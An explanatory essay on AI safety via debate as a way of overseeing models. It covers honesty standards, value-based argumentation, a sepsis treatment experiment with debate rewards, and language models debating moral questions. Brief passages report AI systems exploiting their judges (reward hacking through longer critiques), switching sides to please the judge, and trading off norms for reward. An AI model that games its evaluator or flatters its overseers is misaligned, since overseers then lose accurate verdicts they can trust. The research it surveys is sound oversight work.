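Accurate forecasts alone aren't enough to determine which plan a town should choose. Alice and Bob may correctly agree that the levee would keep the neighbourhood together and that the buyout would save two more lives, but still recommend different plans. A scoring rule would give both the same score, so the council member has to decide which benefit matters more, and the debater who loses may have said nothing false.

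### Three standards of honesty

Someone who asks for an honest debater could mean at least three things:

- Truthfulness: the debater says only true things.
- Sincerity: the debater argues only for the plan it believes is best.
- Reflective endorsement: the debater recommends the plan that the judge would choose after full reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and with unlimited time.

When a debate experiment has a known answer, lying means defending the answer marked as wrong, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out. This makes it easy to overlook the difference between arguing for a wrong answer and arguing against one's own beliefs. The study used subjective questions, for which even the debaters have no correct answer, so it had to measure the models' beliefs before the debate.

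In the levee debate the standards come apart easily. Suppose the council member would choose the buyout after full reflection.

| What Alice does | Truthful? | Sincere? | Would the judge endorse her advice after reflection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes the levee is better and argues for it with true statements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Believes the buyout is better, but argues for the levee with true statements because the council member seems to like it | Yes | No | No |
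| Believes the levee is better, but recommends the buyout with true statements because she expects the council member to prefer it after reflection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Believes the buyout is better and argues for it by exaggerating the risk of a breach | No | Yes | Yes |

Debate is best at enforcing truthfulness, because Bob can expose a false statement about the bank or the river. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not determine which true arguments the debaters present to the judge.

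The rules allow debaters to be sincere but don't reward them for it. Debaters choose their own sides, unlike lawyers in court, and Irving and colleagues would tell judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. But the reward depends on the verdict, so if the council member is sure to favour the levee, a debater that believes the buyout is better gets more reward by recommending the levee.

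A town may not want sincerity anyway, because an adviser with unusual values who always argues for what it believes best is promoting its own values. The advice in the third row looks better, at least if Alice makes clear that she is applying the council member's values, not her own. A financial adviser does much the same when she recommends cautious investments that she would never buy herself.

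### What a judge would choose after reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Amanda Askell, comes closest to the standard of reflective endorsement. They define human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. They leave aside whether some actions are objectively good, because nobody yet knows how to train an AI system to aim for that.

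They then imagine a judge without these limits, who has all the knowledge in the world, can think for as long as they like, and is shown their biases in a way that helps to avoid them. Philosophers call the answer this judge would give a reflective equilibrium, and debate is one way to approximate it. For example, Bob might point out that the council member remembers last summer's street party far better than a drowning forty years ago. If the council member corrects for this, the verdict should move closer to the one they would reach after full reflection.

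Irving and Askell doubt that this ideal is well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the picture of a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing the biases may not reveal a settled answer. The council member might favour the levee after hearing about the families first and the buyout after hearing about the drownings first, and feel equally thoughtful both times. The standard would then not determine which plan an honest debater should recommend. Irving and Askell reply that debate doesn't require people to have consistent values, since trying to convince someone makes sense even if that person relies on intuition and emotion, but they don't claim to know that debate works under those conditions.

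Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who has a bias but will adjust once someone reveals it could reach an unbiased verdict. A judge who welcomes statements that confirm the bias could end up more biased than before, and a debater's best strategy would be to supply them. This suggests that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and don't know which side of it people are on.

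In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues had already raised this doubt about moral questions. They had played an informal game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Lying was extremely difficult because the honest player could narrow the dispute to a spot where a single pixel would expose the lie. A debate about the worth of a neighbourhood has no comparable piece of evidence to settle it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept the game's result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, where people might not be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments".

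The problem could also go unnoticed. A debate follows a single line of argument, so it may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. If Alice and Bob both assume that future residents count as much as present ones, neither will use a turn to defend that assumption. A council member who cares mainly about present residents will then weigh their arguments differently than they intended, and the debaters may not realise why.

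Researchers could test for some of these failures without knowing the right decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés and found that changing only the name, from a white-sounding one to an African American-sounding one, changed the response rate. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate about each résumé. Nobody knows which applicants deserve an interview, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name, so researchers can measure whether debate shrinks the gap in response rates. This test detects one bias that almost everyone rejects, but it wouldn't help with the levee, where people disagree about whether a strong attachment to the neighbourhood is a bias.

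### Attacks that fail

Computer scientists who study argumentation can describe such disagreements without treating either side as mistaken. In the standard model, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, some arguments attack others, and a person may accept any set of arguments that has no internal attacks and answers every attack from outside. The model can show that two opposite positions are both defensible, but in that case it gives no reason to prefer either.

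Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, added values to the model. The paper starts from debates about tax, where one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Both sides may accept that each policy would have its promised effect and that equality and enterprise are both good, and disagree only about which matters more.

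An argument for action usually claims that, in the present circumstances, the action would promote something good. For the levee, this could be "The bank has sunk, so the town should raise it, because that would keep the neighbourhood together." Bob can attack this in five ways:

1. The bank has not sunk.
2. Raising the bank would not keep the neighbourhood together.
3. Another plan, which the town can't combine with this one, would also keep the neighbourhood together.
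4. Keeping the neighbourhood together is not worth promoting.
5. Another plan, which the town can't combine with this one, would promote something more important.

Bench-Capon assumes that everyone accepts the values involved, which sets aside the fourth attack, and concentrates on the fifth. Each argument promotes one value, and each audience ranks the values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if

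A attacks B, and the audience does not rank B's value above A's value.

One argument's attack on another fails if the audience cares more about the value the attacked argument promotes. It succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

In the levee debate, Alice's argument promotes community and Bob's promotes safety. The two arguments attack each other because the town can afford only one plan. For an audience that ranks community first, Bob's attack fails and Alice's succeeds, so the town should raise the levee. For an audience that ranks safety first, the reverse holds and the town should buy the houses. Both audiences heard the same true statements and reasoned correctly.

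The audience that chooses the levee can accept everything Bob said. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) describes such a position as accepting one argument "even though" an argument against it also stands. The council member could say, "Even though the buyout would save two lives, we should keep the neighbourhood together."

The debate game has no such middle category, so Bob loses as much reward here as he would for lying about the survey. If most judges rank community first, training will teach both debaters to recommend levees, whatever they believe. The debaters will have learned the judges' ranking, which is useful if the judges reached it through careful thought, but less useful if it is a habit that a better debate would have changed.

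The model also simplifies what it means to rank values. In the model, an audience that puts community first accepts the argument for the levee whether the buyout would save two lives or two hundred. A real council member would change sides somewhere in between. Most plans also serve several values at once. The raised levee, for example, also makes people safer than the old one does. *Preference-based argumentation: arguments supporting multiple values* extends the model to such cases.

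### Conclusions that hold for every audience

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience should accept it, regardless of how that audience ranks the values. An argument is subjectively acceptable if some audience should accept it, and indefensible if none should. The arguments for the levee and the buyout are both only subjectively acceptable.

A legal example shows how an argument can win over every audience. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. The argument that he was justified rests on the value of life. The objection that he violated Carla's rights rests on the value of property. The reply that he will compensate her also rests on property, so it defeats the objection for everyone. An audience that ranks life first would have accepted Hal's justification even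 without the reply, and one that ranks property first accepts it because compensation addresses the harm to Carla's property.

Someone may then argue that Hal owes Carla nothing because nobody should die for being poor. This argument is based on the value of life, so it defeats the argument for compensation only if the audience ranks life first. The two audiences now disagree about compensation but still agree that Hal could take the insulin.

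Bob could use the same approach in the levee debate. Suppose he proposes moving the care home to higher ground this year, whichever plan the town adopts, because its residents couldn't get out quickly in a flood. Alice objects that they would lose touch with their neighbours. Bob replies that the home could move into an empty school on a hill five minutes' walk away. His reply answers a concern about community in terms of community, so both audiences can accept the move while still disagreeing about the levee.

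Facts can also settle a dispute for everyone. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, because ranking community above a survey result would be wishful thinking. But audiences can take different sides on a fact that is still in doubt, for example if Bob's engineer says the soil can't support a higher bank and Alice's engineer says it can.

| Audience | If the soil can support a higher bank | If it cannot |
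| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks safety first | Buyout | Buyout |
| Ranks community first | Levee | Buyout |

If everyone accepts that the soil is too weak, the buyout becomes objectively acceptable. Until then, a council member who ranks community first can believe Alice's engineer and still support the levee. Bench-Capon therefore says that to persuade a determined opponent, an argument must survive every ranking of values and every way of resolving the uncertain facts. Few arguments about a thirty-year plan will do that, because they depend on forecasts that nobody can confirm yet.

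### Arguing that nobody can rank the plans

If neither plan wins for every audience, an honest debater might say so. Alice could argue that nobody can weigh two lives against a neighbourhood of eighty households, just as she could call Alaska and Bali too dissimilar to compare. The judge would reward her if the claim still held after Bob's reply.

Bob can answer by showing that the comparison is easier than she says. For example, he might show that a higher levee would push floodwater into a second neighbourhood and force more families to leave than the buyout would. The buyout would then be better for both safety and community, so the council could choose it without deciding which matters more.

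Irving and colleagues point out that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Researchers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance in nearly every debate, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which Alice confidently recommends the levee when she should admit ignorance, and Bob can't persuade the judge that her confidence is unjustified. A council member who wants a clear answer may make this failure more likely.

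A soil test may remove doubts about how a plan will turn out, but the council could know every consequence of both plans and still be unable to rank them. If the judge accepts that the plans are incomparable, Alice has given an honest answer, but the council still has to choose.

### A separate verdict for each ranking

Alice and Bob could instead debate which plan the town should choose if safety ranks above community, and then debate the opposite case. This leaves the choice of values to people and makes the question more like a factual one. Once someone fixes a complete ranking of the values, Bench-Capon's model gives exactly one largest set of acceptable arguments, provided that no loop of attacks involves only one value. The judge can find this set quickly by accepting every argument that nothing defeats, removing the arguments those defeat, and repeating with what is left. The judge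 can therefore check whether a debater has reported the result correctly.

Two values can be ranked in two ways, five in 120, and ten in 3,628,800. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether any ranking supports a given argument is NP-complete, as is the search for a perfect judging rule in Heckett and Conitzer's model. An opponent can make part of this work easier. If Alice claims that her conclusion holds for every audience, Bob can refute her by naming one ranking under which it fails, and the judge only has to check that ranking. Bench-Capon also expects most disputes to involve only a few values.

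A harder problem is that people may not have a ranking to give. Bench-Capon and colleagues, following the philosopher John Searle, argue that people usually work out their priorities while deciding what to do, so a debate can't take them as given. A council member might sincerely rank safety first in general, then hear what the buyout would do to the families and discover that they don't rank it first here.

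Their solution is a dialogue that produces the ranking. The person says which arguments to keep and which to reject, and the dialogue adds only the priorities needed to defend that position. For example, a politician might start by rejecting any argument for higher taxes. This risks giving people a justification for what they already wanted. But it can also expose an inconsistency, because a council member who ranks community first to defend the levee must also accept what that ranking implies for the other arguments in the debate.

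The debaters may also dispute which value an argument promotes. If safety ranks first, Alice has a reason to say that isolated old people die sooner, so keeping neighbours together promotes safety. If the judge agrees, both plans now promote safety, each argument defeats the other, and the ranking can't decide between them. *Value-based Argumentation*, a survey of the field, notes that the standard model offers no reason to choose either side of such a dilemma, and that adding values helps only if the two sides appeal to different ones. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, proposes a way for the model itself to include disputes over whether an argument promotes a value. The judge would still have to settle those disputes, and settling Alice's claim requires a forecast of whether isolation would lead to earlier deaths.

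### Several judges

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of randomly chosen judges may be better than one judge's verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* introduces several ways to combine judges, motivated by evidence that groups can be more accurate than individuals.

The mathematical argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of eleven judges has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so voting is less accurate than relying on a single judge. Irving and Askell mention both effects.

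The theorem applies to questions about the soil under the levee, which a judge can get right or wrong. On the choice between safety and community, a vote only shows how many judges hold each ranking. If 55% of residents rank community first, a random panel of three will have a majority for safety about 43% of the time, so the debaters' reward depends heavily on who is on the panel. A larger panel would reduce this noise but also make the larger group's values win almost every time, and debaters would learn that appealing to anyone else's values earns no reward.

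Irving and colleagues also propose giving more weight to better judges, which has a similar drawback. Researchers can identify people who are good at spotting false claims. But if those people also tend to rank safety first, giving them more weight changes the town's priorities as well as the accuracy of its judgments.

With three plans, majority votes may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the town could also wait a year, and three council members rank the plans as follows.

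| Council member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Levee | Buyout | Wait |
| Member 2 | Buyout | Wait | Levee |
| Member 3 | Wait | Levee | Buyout |

Two of the three members prefer the levee to the buyout, two prefer the buyout to waiting, and two prefer waiting to the levee. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

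This undermines one of the simplest arguments for debate. Irving and colleagues point out that if a judge can rank any two holiday destinations, Alice can win only by opening with the best one, because Bob could beat any other. With these three judges, Bob can beat whatever Alice proposes. If they must name their plans at the same time, the game becomes rock, paper, scissors, and each debater does best by recommending a plan at random.

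## A reinforcement-learning experiment on sepsis treatment

Judges with different values can't easily agree on a reward for training. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) avoided this problem by assuming that each patient's clinician had always taken the right action. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions, to train a system to choose sepsis treatments. Part of the reward came from a separate debate about each treatment.

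In sepsis, an infection damages the patient's organs and can kill. Besides giving antibiotics, clinicians have to decide how much fluid to give through a vein and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. General guidelines exist, but the best doses differ between patients, and clinicians have to reconsider them as the patient's condition changes.

### Six features out of 44

The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and covered 18,585 patients, just over 6% of whom died. Sukovic and Radanovic split each patient's treatment into four-hour steps, averaging 13 per patient. At each step, 44 features describe the patient, including blood pressure, age, weight and lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The system then chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible combinations.

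They first trained a baseline policy, a rule for choosing doses, using only clinical rewards. They then trained a second policy whose reward also depended on debates, which work like this:

1. Alice argues for one combination of doses, and Bob argues for the one the baseline policy would choose.
2. They take turns revealing one feature of the patient until the judge has seen six.
3. The judge scores how well those six features support each combination.
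4. The combination with the higher score wins.

Both debaters know all 44 features, but they can only reveal values, without changing or repeating any. In an invented example, Alice argues for more fluid by revealing low blood pressure, high lactate and little urine. Bob replies by revealing that the patient has already received a lot of fluid, has low oxygen saturation and is on a ventilator. He can't explain that extra fluid may collect in the lungs, so the judge must already have learned how to interpret such values.

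The judge is a neural network. Sukovic and Radanovic trained it on pairs of treatments, one that the clinician gave and one picked at random from the other 24. It saw six randomly chosen features and learned to give the clinician's treatment the higher score. If J(A) and J(B) are its scores for two treatments, the probability that it assigns to A being the better one is

e^J(A) / (e^J(A) + e^J(B)).

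For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.5 give a probability of 67%. But in the debate, the higher score always wins, even if the difference is small.

Sukovic and Radanovic trained one debater against a copy of itself, which they updated every 100,000 training steps. They trained another against a separate opponent that received 100,000 training steps for every 4,000 the debater received, so the debater had to learn to defend its case against a very strong rival. For comparison, they also trained an agent alone to find features that supported a given treatment.

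### The debate reward

At each step, the second policy's reward is

reward = (1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the debate reward counts. The debate reward is 5 if the treatment beats the baseline's, −5 if it loses and 0 if the judge scores them equally. The clinical reward is 15 at the end if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with adjustments along the way for organ failure and lactate.

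Suppose λ is 0.5, the patient survives, and the last treatment wins its debate. The reward for that step is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10. If the treatment loses its debate, the reward falls to 5.

| Last step | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient survives, treatment wins debate | 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Patient survives, treatment loses debate | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
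| Patient dies, treatment wins debate | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Patient dies, treatment loses debate | −12.5 | −10 | −7.5 | −5 |

At λ = 0.75, a death with a won debate earns the same reward on the last step as a survival with a lost one. Over a whole stay, debates count for more than the table suggests, because the patient survives or dies only once but there is a debate at every step. Even at λ = 0.25, winning every debate in a 13-step stay instead of losing every one adds 32.5 to the total reward, while survival instead of death adds 22.5. These figures leave out discounting and the intermediate reward adjustments.

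The system learned from old patient records and could not try treatments itself, so each training example paired a treatment that a clinician had given with what followed. The debate reward raised or lowered the value of that treatment. Because the judge had learned to prefer clinicians' choices, the reward mostly encouraged the policy to do what clinicians did.

### How often the judge agreed with the clinician

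Sukovic and Radanovic tested the debaters on patients whose data was not used in training, measuring how often the judge picked the clinician's treatment over a random alternative.

| How the judge's six features were chosen | Judge picks the clinician's treatment |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 65% |
| By SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions | About 70% |
| By trained agents, all six in support of the clinician's treatment | Near 90% |
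| Three by a debater trained against an opponent, three by an adversary | About 85% |
| Three by an agent trained alone, three by an adversary | 38% |

The 90% figure shows that well-chosen features can help a judge who sees little of the patient's record. But this test involved no debate, because nobody argued for the other treatment. An adviser who always supports the right answer will improve a judge's accuracy, but in practice nobody knows beforehand which adviser that is. The agent trained alone did about as well as the others on this test, so practising against an opponent made little difference until an opponent argued back.

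The tests with an adversary are closer to a real debate. Sukovic and Radanovic trained a separate adversary against each agent, holding the agent fixed so the adversary could search for its weaknesses. The two debaters that had practised against opponents still kept the judge at about 85%, well above the 65% for random features. Each figure comes from 1,000 debates, so chance would usually change it by only two or three percentage points.

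Against the agent trained alone, the adversary persuaded the judge to choose the wrong treatment in 62% of cases, using only true facts about the patient. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent had to reveal all three of its features before the adversary revealed any, whereas the debaters trained against opponents could respond as they went. But the agent trained alone did even worse when it took turns with its adversary, because it had learned to pick six features without interruption and wasn't prepared for a debate.

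With four features instead of six, the judge was right about 59% of the time when the features were chosen at random, and still almost 90% of the time when trained agents chose all four to support the clinician. Sukovic and Radanovic also tried rewarding debaters according to the difference between the judge's two scores, much like the graded score Irving and colleagues had proposed. This made little difference without an adversary, but with one, the debaters did slightly worse than under the simple win-or-lose reward.

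SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's output. Sukovic and Radanovic used it to find the six features that mattered most to a policy's decision and showed those to the judge. The debaters unsurprisingly did better, since they were trained to persuade this judge and SHAP was not. A faithful explanation of why a system chose a treatment may also be unconvincing, for instance if the system chose it for a bad reason. The result therefore shows that the debaters were more persuasive, but not that their evidence explained the policy's choices better.

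### Survival against justifiability

A policy that wins more debates may keep fewer patients alive. To measure this trade-off, Sukovic and Radanovic trained policies with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At 0.25, the policy recommended the same treatment as the baseline in about 49% of cases. This fell to 40% at 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 35% at 1. When the two differed, the judge increasingly preferred the new policy's choice as λ rose.

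Sukovic and Radanovic conclude that debate rewards "hardly" reduce performance, but they also describe the trade-off as inherent and advise choosing λ carefully. Their graphs show estimated performance during training, but not how many lives would be lost for a given gain in justifiability. They told their conference audience that a moderate share of debate reward was enough to produce policies that the judge strongly preferred.

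Besides λ, the policies differed in how many steps of recorded rewards were used to learn the value of a treatment. Training used the next six steps for the baseline, three for the policies with mixed rewards, and one for the policy with only debate rewards. Some of the differences between the policies may come from the number of steps.

Even the policy with λ = 1 remained competitive, although it never received a reward for keeping a patient alive. A simple explanation is that clinicians in these records kept about 94% of patients alive, so a policy that learns to do what they did should also do fairly well. On the test scale, where survival scores 1 and death −1, clinicians averaged about 0.88, and even a perfect policy could reach only 1.

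### Estimating survival from old records

Nobody gave the policies' treatments to patients, so Sukovic and Radanovic estimated how the patients would have fared. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy would have done. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe a version of the same method. At each step, they divide the policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment by the clinicians' probability of giving it. Multiplying these ratios over all steps gives the patient's weight, w. If G is the patient's outcome, the estimate is

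(the sum of w × G over all patients) / (the sum of w over all patients).

If three patients have weights of 8, 1 and 1, and only the first survives, the estimate is (8 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.6. The policy appears to do well even though two of the three patients died.

Sun and Tang therefore also report an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example it is 100/66, so the three patients provide about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted ones. Long stays make the problem worse. If the policy is twice as likely as clinicians to choose the recorded treatment at each of 13 steps, the patient's weight is 2^13, or 8,192.

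The sepsis experiment tested its policies on 15% of the patients, about 2,800 people, of whom roughly 170 died. An estimate of which policy saves more lives depends heavily on those deaths, and especially on the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. Clinicians may also have chosen treatments based on information missing from the 44 features, and the calculation can't correct for that.

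Sukovic and Radanovic also report that, for every policy they trained, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because patients who are getting worse may receive unusual doses and are more likely to die whatever the policy recommends.

Most studies of this kind took the four-hour step from a 2018 paper, and it can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, without debate, and found that policies trained on one- or two-hour steps performed best overall when training used a fixed model of clinicians' behaviour. With one-hour steps, each patient would have about four times as many debates but still only one reward for survival, so the same λ would give debates much more influence.

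### What "justified" means here

Sukovic and Radanovic treated the clinician's choice as correct, which gave them a known answer at every step and let them score the judge. But this means a "justified" treatment in this experiment is one that, judging from six features, looks like something a clinician would do. The trade-off they found is therefore between estimated survival and agreement with clinicians.

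Whether agreement is desirable depends on why the baseline disagrees. If the baseline has found a better treatment, the debate reward pushes the new policy back towards a worse one. If the treatment only looks better because few patients in the records received it, the same push may prevent harm. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that a system that imitates clinicians can't improve on them, while one that maximises estimated survival drifts towards treatments whose benefits can't be verified from the records. Its method balances these risks when making a recommendation, without using debate.

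The wrong answers were also fairly easy to recognise, because Sukovic and Radanovic picked the alternatives at random. A random alternative to a small dose of fluid could be a very large one, whereas clinicians are more likely to disagree about small differences in dose. When the alternatives were neighbouring doses, the judge's accuracy on random features fell.

A comparison with a better-informed judge is more favourable to debate. Sukovic and Radanovic trained another judge that saw all 44 features and used its verdicts as the reward. The resulting policies agreed with clinicians about as often as those trained on debates with six features. Their estimated performance was similar too, although the advantage of training with the fully informed judge seemed to grow with λ. So for this task, debaters could give the judge most of the information it needed with only six of the 44 features.

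The features came straight from the record, so debaters could mislead only by choosing which ones to show, as in the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey. They argued about present facts and could not forecast, for example, how the patient would respond to more fluid. They also could not argue about whether a small gain in survival would be worth a longer stay on a ventilator, because the researchers had already decided what mattered when they set the rewards.

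No person judged the debates. Sukovic and Radanovic warn that people tend to accept a weak argument if its conclusion seems plausible, especially when short of time, and that different people would prefer different treatments. Debaters could learn to exploit such biases. They also found it hard to say what should count as an argument outside a table of patient data. They suggest sentences or references for text, and records of earlier decisions for other sequential tasks.

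### Later work on debate as a reward

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the sepsis experiment with human judges or applied its method to another series of decisions. The closest later work is *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), in which software representatives of different stakeholders debate whether an agent has broken a norm. They use formal argumentation, the field that Bench-Capon's models belong to. The agent receives the result as a signal separate from its ordinary reward. In tests, it learned to follow the norms, adapted when a human operator changed them, and sometimes compromised on them for a better reward. Stakeholders have a say in what counts as wrong, whereas the sepsis experiment had only the clinicians' choices. However, the debates only address whether an action broke a norm and do not compare it with an alternative.

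Researchers used arguments to shape agents' rewards before AI safety via debate was proposed. According to the survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024), Gao and colleagues used value-based argumentation in 2012 to add expert knowledge to the rewards of agents playing simulated robot football. Gao and Toni extended the work to several learning agents in 2014.

Research on language models has gone further in using debate verdicts as a training reward, but for single answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for longer. Training directly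 on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so the researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words. Debaters in the sepsis experiment could not do this, since each could reveal only three true numbers. If they explained their choices in words, the experiment would need some protection against long arguments that exploit the judge.

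The sepsis debaters also knew 38 facts about the patient that the judge never saw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the improvement in the sepsis experiment may therefore come from the debaters' extra information, and the improvement might shrink if the judge could read the whole record.

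Some papers on choosing actions use the word "debate" more loosely. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), which is about customer-service agents, includes a "debate" baseline in which a model proposes three possible next actions and a judge picks the safest and most accurate. The judge's choice determines the agent's next action but is not used to train the agent.

The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mostly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against other ways of supervising agents. One difficulty it mentions is that open-ended work often has no labels showing whether each step was right.

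## Experiments with language models debating moral questions

Sukovic and Radanovic could score their judge because they treated the clinician's choice as correct. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues had language models debate questions such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. They had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so they recorded which side each model chose to defend, who won, and how good the arguments were.

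### Finding out what the models believe

The researchers started with 300 questions. Two hundred were dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset, each a choice between two actions. Another 50 were moral scenarios from cognitive science papers, and the other 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

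Before any debates, each of the four models answered every question five times. Each answer had to take a clear stance in at most 50 words, and the model's most frequent answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145 questions.

Carro and colleagues call this a relatively weak way to measure beliefs. The filter also tends to remove hard questions, since a model's answers are more likely to waver on them. The remaining questions include whether a judge should take a large bribe and whether a shopper should mock a stranger's height to amuse friends, which few people would need a debate to decide.

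The models argued in three settings:

| Setting | How it works | Verdicts per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential debate | The first speaker picks a side and the opponent must take the other. The second speaker reads each argument before answering it. | 12 |
| Simultaneous debate | Both write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds. Each model argues both sides, and the judge reads the arguments in both orders. | 24 |
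| Consultancy | One model argues and the judge questions it. | 8 |

Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and could not concede.

### Siding with the judge

Before a sequential debate or a consultancy, the researchers described the judge to a model and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description by hand to make the judge seem to disagree with the model. For example, one model put duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice.

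All four models often switched to the side that the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely departed from their beliefs when they had no description of the judge. The difference was statistically significant in both settings (p < 0.0001), though the p-value doesn't measure its size. Claude and Gemini switched less often when they expected an opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often, so the prospect of a rebuttal did not reliably keep models to what they believed.

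Carro and colleagues describe the switching as sycophancy. But the prompt told each model that its goal was to convince the judge, and a debater that wants to win should pick the side the judge already favors. The result shows that the models understood how to win the debate. It is weaker evidence about whether they would drop a belief when someone simply asked for advice. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which also uses moral dilemmas without correct answers, objects to tests that measure how often a model yields but not why, and here the prompt gave the models an obvious reason to switch.

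Carro and colleagues described a vindictive judge to the debaters, but the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no personality, so a model that changed sides to please the judge gained nothing by it. The debaters received no training, so they could not learn from the verdicts whether flattering the judge works and had only the description to go on. Testing whether siding with the judge helps a debater win requires a judge who holds the belief in question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer because it instructs some AI judges to take into account a belief that they stated before the debate, although its questions have correct answers.

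### Speaking first or last

In the sequential debates, the second speaker won more than half the time in every pairing of models, and the wins were well beyond what chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. Each pairing had 290 debates, and a speaker with no advantage would win more than 162 of them (56%) only about 2% of the time. Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to the format, which gives that speaker one more opportunity to attack and a last turn that nobody can answer.

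The second speaker's advantage may come from how sides were assigned rather than from speaking order. The first speaker picked a side, often the one that an imaginary judge favoured and that the model itself rejected. The second speaker was then left with the side the first speaker believed in. If the real judge tended to share that belief, the second speaker would win more often even if order made no difference. To use invented numbers, suppose the judge picks the popular side 80% of the time and the first speaker takes the unpopular side in 60% of debates. The second speaker then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. Reversing who opens wouldn't remove the problem, because the new first speaker also picks a side.

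Other studies have found an advantage for whoever speaks first:

- In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers had not deliberately introduced a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%.
- *When Order Matters* (2026) puts one strong model and two weak ones in a discussion that ends in a majority answer. The strong model's influence on that answer was 80% when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Accuracy was 69% and 66%.
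- *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, all played by models. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' early attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first. By the closing remarks, it made no difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

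These studies differ in too many ways to settle which speaking position is better. Two of them have no judge, so the last speaker can't gain an advantage by leaving a judge with a final impression. Speaking in turn may also affect some models more than others. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict on a dilemma when the models answered at the same time, but readily followed the others when they answered in sequence.

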